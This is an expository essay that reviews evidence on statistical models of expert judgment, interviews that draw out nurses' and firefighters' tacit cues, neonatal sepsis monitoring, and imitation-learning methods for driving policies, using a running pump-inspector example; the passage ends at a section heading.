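*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found similar figures across 52 tasks that resembled real decisions. The models' advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the range of uncertainty for experts included zero. In 11 of the 52 tasks, people did better than their models. These people included experienced polygraph examiners judging whether someone was lying and clinicians estimating intelligence from inkblot tests. The difference between experts and novices is not settled, because when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data for measurement error, the models' advantage grew, its pattern across experts and novices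 changed, and they found no clear evidence that expertise mattered.

On the fairest reading, then, a linear model of a skilled judge performs about as well on average as the judge. That would still be useful, since the model is cheap and isn't subject to fatigue. But the two may fail on different cases even if their averages are equal.

### The broken leg

Meehl is best known for a 1954 book in which he reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians. The same book describes the most famous exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

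The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the cases used to build it. A person can work out that a broken leg will probably keep someone from going to the cinema, even if she has never seen such a case, because she knows that a broken leg makes it hard to move and that going to the cinema involves moving.

The same thing can happen to a model of the pump inspector in two ways. First, the model's inputs may not include cracks in the housing. A model that receives only noise and heat readings will rate a cracked pump the same as an intact one with the same readings. Better sensors would fix this. Second, a crack may be clearly visible in the recording but have no effect on the prediction, because the inspector never encountered one while the system was observing. If none of the past pumps had a crack, there is no way to calculate a weight for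 it from the data. A single past example would make the calculation possible, but the weight would be very unreliable.

The averaging that makes the model accurate can also make this problem worse. Suppose the inspector once rejected a pump with normal readings because it had a crack. That decision does not fit her usual weights, so a linear model without a cue for cracks averages it out, just as it would an error caused by fatigue.

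Correlation, the usual measure of success, would not reveal the problem either. In Goldberg's study, moving one psychotic patient from the wrong end of the scale to the correct end would have raised a clinician's correlation by less than 0.01. The study also provides little evidence about rare conditions, since 47% of the patients were psychotic.

### Letting people override the model

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact missing from the model that justifies overruling it. This is a problem for the obvious solution of using the model for routine cases and letting the expert overrule it when she sees such a fact.

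Leli and Filskov (1984) compared a statistical rule with clinicians in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*. The rule correctly classified 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working from the same test results got 58% right. When these clinicians also received the rule's answer and could accept or reject it, they improved to 75%, still below the 83% they would have reached by always accepting it. Less experienced clinicians improved from 63% to 68% with the rule's answer.

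*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern outside the clinic. It studied companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on useful private information, their workers should have stayed longer.

One explanation Dawes offers for such overconfidence is that people remember the times they beat the formula and forget the others. He recommends that clinicians keep written records of their predictions. He also reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better overall.

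Meehl (1958), in *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?*, advised people to overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. This is sound advice when the exception is a plain fact that anyone would accept. It is harder to apply to the inspector's feeling that something is wrong with a pump, because her confidence doesn't reliably show whether she is right.

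The evidence on overriding also counts all mistakes of a given kind equally, which suits dangerous work poorly. Critics made a similar objection at the time, that a correlation doesn't reflect how much harm different errors do. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve choosing the best candidates from a group, so only the ranking matters, and that the critics had not specified the harms. His reply is reasonable for university admissions. An inspector, however, has to decide whether each pump is safe, and the consequences of a mistake are easy to describe, since a needless rejection means a second inspection and a missed fault may kill someone.

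Suppose the inspector rejects 20 pumps that the model would pass, and she is right about only one. She has made 19 errors to prevent one, so her overrides reduce accuracy. They are still worthwhile if missing a fault is worse than 19 unnecessary inspections. The case for letting her pass pumps that the model would reject is much weaker, because her mistakes there would be missed faults.

A model of an inspector's judgments that leaves out her overrides could make fewer mistakes than she does and still be more dangerous. Suppose she misjudges the wear on 600 of 10,000 pumps but catches the one with a cracked housing. The model makes only 400 mistakes on the same pumps, but one of them is passing the cracked pump.

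## Neonatal nurses and the critical decision method

The critical decision method is a structured interview that takes an expert back through one real, difficult incident to find the cues and expectations behind each judgment. An interviewer might ask an inspector about the one pump she rejected for an unusual reason, which a linear model would average away. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders for the US Army, and Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described it in a journal article in 1989. Some of its best-known results come from neonatal intensive care units, which look after premature and very sick newborns.

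### How fire commanders decide

Kahneman and Klein recount that Klein's team found fire commanders usually considered just one option, although the team had expected them to compare two. Commanders rarely have time for textbook decision analysis, which involves listing every option, estimating the value and probability of each outcome, and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

The team explained this with the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises a situation as typical of a kind he knows, and so knows what goal he can achieve, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what response is usual. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe three versions of the process, which differ in how much the commander checks his response before acting.

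In the simplest version, the commander acts at once. For example, he sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls for a second alarm. If he has more time, he first imagines carrying out the response. In the most complex version, he finds a flaw and moves on to the next most typical response. One commander, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered his options one at a time and never compared two side by side. He saw that the usual harness would not work, rejected a second standard piece of equipment, and then thought through a rescue with a ladder belt, which he used.

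A recording of that rescue would show the ladder belt but not the two pieces of equipment he rejected. A system trained to imitate him might learn to use ladder belts on overpasses even when the harness would be better.

The model rests largely on commanders' accounts of their own thinking, and someone who compared two options within a second might not remember doing so. But Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

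### The interview, step by step

Klein and MacGregor asked about unusual incidents because experts handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to say about them, while a completely new problem makes everyone a novice. Expertise is "stretched far enough to become visible" in the cases between these extremes, which an expert can solve only by drawing on her experience. Hoffman had also found tough cases productive. Researchers can rarely ask experts to think aloud during such cases, because they can't schedule emergencies and few people want to narrate while handling one.

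With the pump inspector, an interview might go like this:

1. The interviewer helps her choose an incident, usually from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. She picks a quiet pump with a normal gauge reading that she rejected.
2. She tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clarify.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what she could see, hear or feel at each point.
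4. They mark each change in her assessment. At first she thought the pump was sound. Then she saw fresh grease and became suspicious. When she felt that the casing was warm, she decided that a bearing was worn.
5. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next and what else she could have done.
6. The interviewer asks where a novice would have gone wrong. She answers that a trainee would have trusted the silence.

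A good enough recording would contain the grease, the warmth and the rejection, along with thousands of other details. The interview shows which details mattered and how they connect.

The questions in step 5 cover several kinds of knowledge. Klein and MacGregor give these examples from their studies of firefighters:

| The interviewer asks about | Example |
|---|---|
| Cues | The colour of the smoke indicated how hot the fire was. |
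| Causes | The way a roof was built determined whether firefighters could stand on it. |
| Changes of goal | A commander realised that his crew could not put the fire out and had to evacuate the building instead. |
| Similar past cases | A commander remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports burned, so he moved the crowd back. |

The third and fourth rows are especially hard to learn by watching. An observer would see the commander move the crowd but not the earlier fire that prompted him to do it.

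Interviewers can also ask what would have happened if the expert had not acted, which brings out expectations she never had to state. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions can lead people to give reasons that had little to do with their thinking. Most of their own questions are about what the expert saw, knew or considered.

The method works least well on the fastest judgments. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly difficult to get the cues behind immediate recognition, because experts are less conscious of them. Cues were easier to get when the expert had time to deliberate. Even so, their interviews with paramedics produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. In another project, a sponsor that was considering an expert system abandoned the idea after reading their short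 case histories of data analysts.

### Signs of infection missing from the literature

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of neonatal nurses. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses could not at first describe how they did this. When the researchers took them through specific incidents, their answers revealed many warning signs, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature.

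A few signs were the opposite of those that doctors look for in adults. This finding is valuable because anyone who relied on adult medicine would have misread those signs. Dawes had shown that the exact weights in a statistical model matter little as long as every cue counts in the right direction, and the nurses supplied the right direction for these signs.

The study supports D'Agapeyeff's observation that a suitable case can get experts to explain what they otherwise leave unsaid. The nurses could not answer a general question about their method, but they could answer detailed questions about a particular baby.

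Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, then confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a course for new nurses. The course spread widely through the profession. Confirmation at a second hospital makes it less likely that the cues were a local habit, but agreement between nurses is weaker evidence than a comparison with what happened to the babies. The original grant's summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, describes a similar check, in which experienced and novice nurses would judge how valid and useful the results were.

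### Early and late signs of a bowel disease

Laura Militello, a researcher at Klein's company, applied the method to necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and often perforates it. Her 1995 paper, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, reports that it affects between 1% and 7.7% of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Survival depends on catching it early, but the first signs look much like those of an immature digestive system.

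Militello interviewed nurses from three hospitals for one and a half to two hours each. Fourteen were highly experienced, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had between one and three years in such units. She asked each nurse for three kinds of incident:

- one in which the nurse suspected the disease and was right;
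- one in which the nurse suspected it and was wrong;
- one in which a baby had the disease and the nurse missed the early signs or thought it was something else.

Asking nurses about their mistakes as well as their successes strengthened the design. If nurses describe only their correct hunches, nobody can tell whether the same signs also appear in babies who turn out to be healthy.

Militello divided the stories at each point where the nurse's assessment changed. She found 117 changes, an average of 3.8 per incident. For each change, she recorded the cues, the nurse's level of concern, whether the nurse suspected the disease and what the nurse did. She used these records to build a framework with three groups of signs.

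| Early signs in the gut | Signs of infection | Late signs in the gut |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | Change in colour | Discoloured belly |
| Fluid or milk left in the stomach | Poor circulation | Hard or tender belly |
| Hidden blood in the stool | Change in activity | No bowel sounds |
| Visible loops of bowel | More pauses in breathing or slowings of the heart | Visible blood in the stool |
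| Vomiting | Unstable temperature or a change in oxygen needs | Dramatic change in any early sign |
| | The look of the baby | |

An experienced nurse who sees one or two early signs in the gut starts to suspect the disease and looks for others. If at least two early gut signs appear with signs of infection, she will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the unit can stop feeding the baby and a doctor can examine it. Any late sign needs immediate attention.

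Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but they concentrated on the belly and often didn't separate early signs from late ones. The nurses added the order in which signs appear, a way to combine them, and the habit of judging each one against what was normal for that baby. When something looked wrong, they searched the baby's chart for a harmless explanation. They also knew what should come next if the disease was developing.

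Militello's counts suggest why the combination matters. Nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29% of shifts at the lowest of four levels of concern, 45% at the second, 44% at the third and 19% at the highest. The sign was about equally common at the two middle levels, so something else must have distinguished those levels.

Gazarian (2012), in *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, reviewed eight nursing studies and found the same habit. In the studies of clinical situations, nurses followed patterns of faint, ambiguous signs over time rather than relying on single cues, and they kept comparing the patient's present state with the previous one.

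An AI system that watched these nurses handle enough cases could learn that they call a doctor when certain signs appear together. The earliest stage would be much harder to learn, because a nurse whose concern is still low may do nothing more visible than open a chart.

### Why the two groups hardly differed

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the highly experienced nurses and the less experienced ones. She suggested that the second group was still too experienced, since all five had been nursing for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn the strategies.

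The disease is common enough for this to be plausible. At Militello's rates, a unit that admits 500 babies a year would see 5 to 38 cases. A nurse there could see several cases in two years and hear about others from colleagues. She would also get fairly quick feedback, because a baby with the disease soon becomes visibly ill. These are close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for real expertise, whereas the pump inspector has far fewer faults to learn from.

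A less encouraging explanation is that the study missed a real difference, which could easily happen with only five nurses in one group. Another is that it compared the strategies nurses described, which may differ less than their skill. Two nurses could both say they watch "the look of the baby" even if only one of them is good at spotting a slight change in its colour.

Later work with a wider range of experience did find a difference. For *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition of Sepsis*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) interviewed four interns, four senior residents and six faculty physicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The experts described testing hypotheses and having their expectations violated more often than the novices did. This fits Militello's explanation, although 14 interviews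 are again a small sample.

It also fits the recognition-primed model. A doctor who expects a patient to improve after treatment will notice if the patient doesn't, while an intern without that expectation won't be surprised. This surprise could help with rare failures, because an expert can notice that a case isn't following its usual course without having seen that failure before.

### How far to trust a remembered case

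Everyone in these interviews knows the outcome. A nurse who knows that a baby became ill may remember a faint change of colour as more obvious than it seemed at the time, and forget other odd signs that turned out not to matter.

Klein and MacGregor reply that people remember such incidents well, even after a year or more, because lives were sometimes at stake and they have since thought and talked about what happened. Going through the incident more than once, from different points in time, also resembles a technique that has improved the accuracy of eyewitness testimony. But thinking and talking about an event can change the memory as well as preserve it. Experts were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the written accounts, which shows that the interviewers recorded their stories faithfully, but not that the stories were accurate. Researchers could check some details against hospital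 charts, such as when a baby's belly began to swell.

The choice of incident is another problem. Klein and MacGregor themselves warn that experts recall vivid and recent events most easily, and that this will influence which ones they describe. Militello's questions about false alarms and missed cases help, but a collection of stories cannot show how often each sign appears in babies who never become ill.

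Suppose that 40 of 1,000 babies develop the bowel disease, and that a certain early sign appears in 80% of them but also in 30% of the others. Nurses describing real cases of the disease will often mention the sign. But it will appear in 32 babies with the disease and 288 without it, so only 10% of the babies who show it are ill. If two further signs are equally common, and the three are unrelated within each group, 44% of babies with all three signs will be ill. The nurses are right to look for clusters, but only data on ordinary babies can show how large a cluster should be before someone calls a doctor. This matters in practice because Militello warns that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay.

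The results also depend on the researchers' judgment. Klein and MacGregor describe their analysis of decision points as largely inferential. To check her coding, Militello had two people independently code 24 of the 117 shifts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.81 for cues and for level of concern, 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, and 0.50 for the nurse's actions. The coding of cues was therefore quite reliable. This answers the complaint that different researchers would read the same transcript differently, but it does not show whether the nurse remembered correctly.

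Interviewers may also stop too soon. Klein and MacGregor cite research in which people given a structured list of possible causes thought it was more complete than it was. An expert who has answered every question on the interviewer's list may likewise wrongly believe she has covered everything.

The method has had few outside checks. Managers or colleagues usually decide who counts as an expert, researchers seldom test the results against what happened to patients, and much of the work comes from people connected with Klein's company. The nurses' cues may still be right, and the finding that some were missing from the literature doesn't depend on perfect memory. But the interviews are better at discovering possible signs than at showing how much weight each one deserves.

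Training is one way to use the candidates. Limits on residents' working hours had left new doctors with fewer chances to manage critically ill patients, so Patterson and colleagues designed simulations in which novices have to seek out, interpret and act on the relevant cues. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, used interviews to write realistic scenarios about sepsis in adults. They then ran a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in rounds until they largely agree, to decide what to teach and how. Both projects were about designing training. A stronger test would be whether the trainees go on to catch more infections.

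### A warning sign from outcome data

Researchers at the University of Virginia looked for early signs of sepsis in babies' heartbeats instead of asking nurses. They compared heartbeat recordings with records of which babies later developed an infection. In the hours or days before a diagnosis, the time between heartbeats often varied less than usual, and the heart sometimes slowed briefly.

These two changes can hide each other, because a few sharp slowings raise the overall variability of an almost perfectly regular heartbeat and make it look healthier. The researchers therefore combined measures of how much the intervals between beats vary, how far slowings outweigh speedings-up, and how irregular the sequence is. They used a statistical model to turn these into an index of a baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours, relative to the average risk. They then validated it on babies at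 a second hospital.

The pattern would have been hard to see on an ordinary heart monitor. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, a commentary, notes that the average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute around the time of diagnosis, while the index rose visibly. A model trained to predict what nurses do would therefore have been unlikely to learn the pattern, which was in the recordings but was found only by using outcome labels.

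Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring in very low birth weight neonates*, tested the index in a randomised trial of 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. Monitors in nine intensive care units calculated the index for every baby but displayed it for only half. The researchers told staff that a rising index should prompt them to examine the baby and consider blood tests, but did not require any particular action.

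| | Index displayed (1,500 babies) | Index hidden (1,489 babies) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 122 (8.1%) | 152 (10.2%) | 0.04 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10.0%) | 61 of 379 (16.1%) | 0.01 |
| Blood cultures per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

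The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if displaying the index had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The P value for the main outcome was slightly above that. There was about one fewer death for every 48 babies monitored. This is a large benefit if it is real, but deaths were one of four secondary outcomes, and a P value of 0.04 on a secondary outcome needs more caution than the same value on the main one.

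The fall in deaths after proven sepsis suggests that the index worked as intended, by helping staff treat infections sooner. That comparison is not fully randomised, because it includes only babies with proven sepsis, and displaying the index led to more blood tests. Extra tests could have detected more mild infections and made the death rate look lower. But the group with the display had slightly fewer proven cases, which makes this explanation less likely.

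Later evidence adds detail but does not repeat the experiment. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring* cites a further analysis of the same trial, in which deaths after infection fell from 19.6% to 11.8%. The developers say in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring* that the benefits have lasted. They have a stake in the result, and Medical News Today reported that the monitor's manufacturer co-sponsored the trial with the US National Institutes of Health. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* notes that what a given score means depends heavily on how premature the baby is. Poorer countries have less access to such monitoring, according to *Aligning neonatal sepsis triage diagnostics*.

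The index may also help with necrotizing enterocolitis, the bowel disease Militello studied. *Methods of identifying surgical Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, a systematic review, describes research in which the index rose up to 16 hours before diagnosis in babies who later needed surgery, and 6 hours before in milder cases. The finding still needs confirmation in other hospitals.

A high score cannot replace a nurse's judgment. Moorman and colleagues show the record of a baby whose risk rose from below average to four times the average. The baby had mild trouble feeding, and a blood test found a bacterial infection. But the average risk of proven sepsis on a given day was 0.62%, so a fourfold risk is about 2.5%, or one baby in 40. Someone still has to examine the baby and decide what is wrong, using signs such as colour and activity that a heart monitor does not record.

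The method also needs many known failures. In the trial, 737 babies, about a quarter of the total, had proven sepsis. At a rate of one dangerous fault in 10,000 pumps, one inspector would have to work for about 670 years to collect that many examples.

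## Driving policies learned from human drivers

Learning by observation has a better chance in driving than in pump inspection or neonatal nursing. Cameras record most of what a driver responds to, each trip contains thousands of decisions, and anyone can recognise a collision. Researchers can also let a trained program drive in a simulator and count its crashes, instead of only checking how often it agrees with the human driver.

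### Driving as a prediction problem

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action. Researchers divide a recording of a human driver into moments, perhaps five or ten per second. The model receives the camera image from each moment, and researchers treat the driver's use of the steering wheel and pedals as the correct output. They adjust the model until its outputs match the driver's actions as closely as possible, then test it on trips they left out of the training. They call the trained model a policy because it gives an action for every situation.

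This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train programs to label photographs. Unlike a labelling error, however, a steering error changes the next images from the camera.

Suppose the drivers in the recording always stay near the middle of the lane. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than any of those drivers went. The recording has no example of steering back from there, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car moves even further from familiar situations. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use, and here the model's own errors cause it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Dean Pomerleau, who developed an early self-driving vehicle, with first observing the problem in 1989.

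### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the damage from this drift can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would meet. Each bad decision adds at most 1 to the policy's loss. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them. With drift, the extra loss can grow with T²ε, because there are T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T decisions.

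For example, take a policy that errs once in 1,000 decisions.

| Expected extra cost | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no after-effects (Tε) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Every decision after the first mistake is also wrong | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Upper limit (T²ε) | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the value in the first row but nearly quadruples the value in the second. The policy has the same 0.1% error rate in both rows, so a test on recorded trips can't distinguish them.

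Errors usually compound less in driving than the second row indicates, because a car that has drifted a little can often get back to the middle of the lane. How much they compound therefore depends on whether the policy has learned to recover, and good drivers give it few examples of recovery.

### Expert queries in the learner's own situations

A method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", supplies the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

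1. The expert drives, and researchers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those situations.
4. Researchers add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in testing.

Step 3 consists of expert queries, which ask an expert what to do in cases that the learner or the designer has chosen. These queries lower the limit on the extra cost from T²ε to about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies reach, and u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within five decisions, u is at most 5, and the limits of 10 and 40 in the table become 0.5 and 1.

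The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, even the expert can't undo it, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With behavioural cloning, training on more laps driven by a person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added about one lap of new data per round, and the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

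In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. More demonstrations did not help, but DAgger queried the expert about that position, and the policy learned to get free.

The third test was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter as a clue to the next. Here a mistake affects only a small part of the next input. Behavioural cloning identified 83.6% of letters correctly and DAgger 85.5%, a much smaller gain.

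Pump inspection is closer to the handwriting test than to the kart race. If an AI system wrongly passes one pump, the mistake doesn't change the next pump on the bench. Compounding errors matter more when the system has to investigate. For example, a system that skips touching the casing won't get the temperature reading that would have led the inspector to open the pump.

With DAgger, the policy also has to drive badly before the expert can correct it, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a public road.

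### Causal confusion

A policy may also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary driving policies. The first receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's braking well on recorded trips, but only the second drives well on the road.

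The first policy has learned to brake when the light is on. This rule is nearly always right in the recording, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, which keeps the light on. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on. A policy shows causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what prompts that action, such as a pedestrian in the road.

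The same thing could happen with the pump inspector. If she picks up a red tag just before she records a rejection, a system trained on the video could predict her rejections almost perfectly by looking for the tag. Without her there, it would pass every pump, because nobody would pick up a tag.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. Trained programs served as the experts. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations, one of which also included the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

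The policies in both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act, the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In *Pong*, the policy trained with the number on the screen predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang's group that found the same pattern in a realistic driving game. The experiment compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

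| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in that row is uncertain. Still, it is risky to choose between policies by how well they predict recorded decisions, because doing so here would have meant choosing the policy that drove worse.

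### Finding the real cue

Analysing the recording more carefully does not necessarily identify the real cues. De Haan and colleagues applied a standard test to the hill-climbing task, measuring how much each feature helps to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. The two real causes supplied only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information, while the irrelevant feature supplied 0.027. The test fails because the car's present state follows almost entirely from its previous state, so even a real cause adds almost no new information.

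The researchers' own solution starts with a network that can work from any subset of the available features. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, and each gives a policy based on a different guess about what the expert responds to. To find a good subset, the researchers either let the policies act and compare their total scores, or find the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

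Comparing scores identified the real causes in the hill-climbing and hopping tasks. After tens of trial runs, performance was close to that of the version without the misleading feature. Comparing scores also improved performance in all three Atari games. Expert queries helped in the hill-climbing and hopping tasks and required far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one task and tens of thousands for the other to do about as well. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

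These gains came from trial runs and answers to questions, without further observation. In the pump example, a designer could put a red tag on a pump in good condition and ask the inspector about it. Her answer would show at once that the tag doesn't matter, whereas in another year of video the tag and the rejection would still appear together every time.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that causal confusion is a more visible case of the drift that a policy's own actions cause, not a separate problem. The tests by de Haan and colleagues partly fit this view, since DAgger eventually overcame the confusion. But knowing that a misleading cue is causing the trouble still saves a great many queries.

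### Copying the previous action

The expert's previous action may be the most common misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the recording covers 20 seconds of waiting and 10 seconds of driving, with ten decisions per second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver on 299 of the 300 decisions. It misses only the decision to move off when the light turns green, so if it controlled the car, the car would never start moving.

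A policy can learn this habit without an explicit record of the previous action, because two successive camera frames show whether the car is moving. This creates a dilemma, since the policy also needs several frames to judge how fast other cars are going.

Wen and colleagues tested for the habit in six simulated robot tasks by predicting each action from the previous nine. If a policy is copying its own earlier actions, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's. This was true in all six tasks, and for a humanoid robot the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Policies with more repetitive actions also tended to perform worse. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for a running robot never started to move.

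As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of what it has seen, and penalise the policy when the prediction is correct. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy loses only the information about the past that it doesn't need. They report significant improvements across their tasks. The method uses only recordings, with no queries or trial runs, but applying it requires knowing in advance which cue to suppress, as the researchers did.

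### 100,000 miles in San Francisco

Small simulated tasks do not show whether a very large recording would solve these problems. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test at Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. The training data consisted of 6.4 million ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

To find the dangerous segments, they trained a separate model to predict whether Waymo's own planning software would crash, or nearly crash, if it drove through the same scene in a simulator. That model learned from about 86,000 segments that people had labelled. The researchers then compared four ways of training a policy:

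- **Behavioural cloning** predicts the human driver's actions.
- **Closed-loop imitation** lets the policy drive in a simulator during training and adjusts it until its driving resembles the human's.
- **Reinforcement learning** improves the policy by trial and error in the simulator, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.
- **The combined method** uses behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning together.

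All four policies in the next table learned from the most difficult 10% of segments. The middle columns give the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road.

| | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
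| Reinforcement learning | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Combined method | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

The paper's main result is that the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% compared with closed-loop imitation on the hardest 1%. Compared with plain behavioural cloning, the reduction was 55%.

Imitation was adequate where demonstrations were plentiful. On the full mix of segments, closed-loop imitation covered more of the route than the combined method and had slightly fewer failures, though the difference in failures was no larger than the variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress largely corrected the combined method's slowness with little loss of safety.

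Reinforcement learning alone did badly on ordinary driving, swerving and accelerating abruptly, because nobody had written a reward for driving like a person. The demonstrations taught this style, which the researchers would have found hard to specify. The penalty added information that the demonstrations rarely contained.

The results also allow a rough estimate of where the improvement on the hardest 1% came from.

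| Policy | Failures in the hardest 1% | What the change added |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning on all segments | 9.74% | |
| Behavioural cloning on the hardest 10% | 5.79% | A choice of difficult recordings |
| Closed-loop imitation on the hardest 10% | 4.21% | Practice in a simulator |
| Combined method on the hardest 10% | 2.59% | A penalty for dangerous driving |

Choosing which recordings to use accounted for more than half of the total improvement, but only approximately, because the policies also differ in other technical ways. The first step is a fair comparison, and there a policy trained on 400,000 difficult segments was safer than one trained on 6.4 million ordinary ones. Selection can go too far, since behavioural cloning on only the hardest 1% failed in 7.66% of these cases, probably because 40,000 segments were too few.

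This first gain still counts as observation, because the policy learned only from what human drivers did. But the researchers needed information about crashes to identify the difficult segments. An employer with five years of pump recordings would need similar information, such as outcome labels, to find the few hours worth studying.

The penalty also covered only the dangers that someone had thought to include, and it left out traffic rules. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures from each of two methods. Seven of the combined method's failures came from entering the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. Another 15 of the combined method's failures were collisions in which a simulated car hit the policy's car, partly because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react.

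Inspection is a harder problem than driving in two respects. The pump faults occur only once in 10,000 inspections, while the difficult segments were the hardest 1% of driving. A simulator can also measure the distance between two cars, but nobody can write a comparable formula for whether a pump seems wrong.

### More driving or rarer driving

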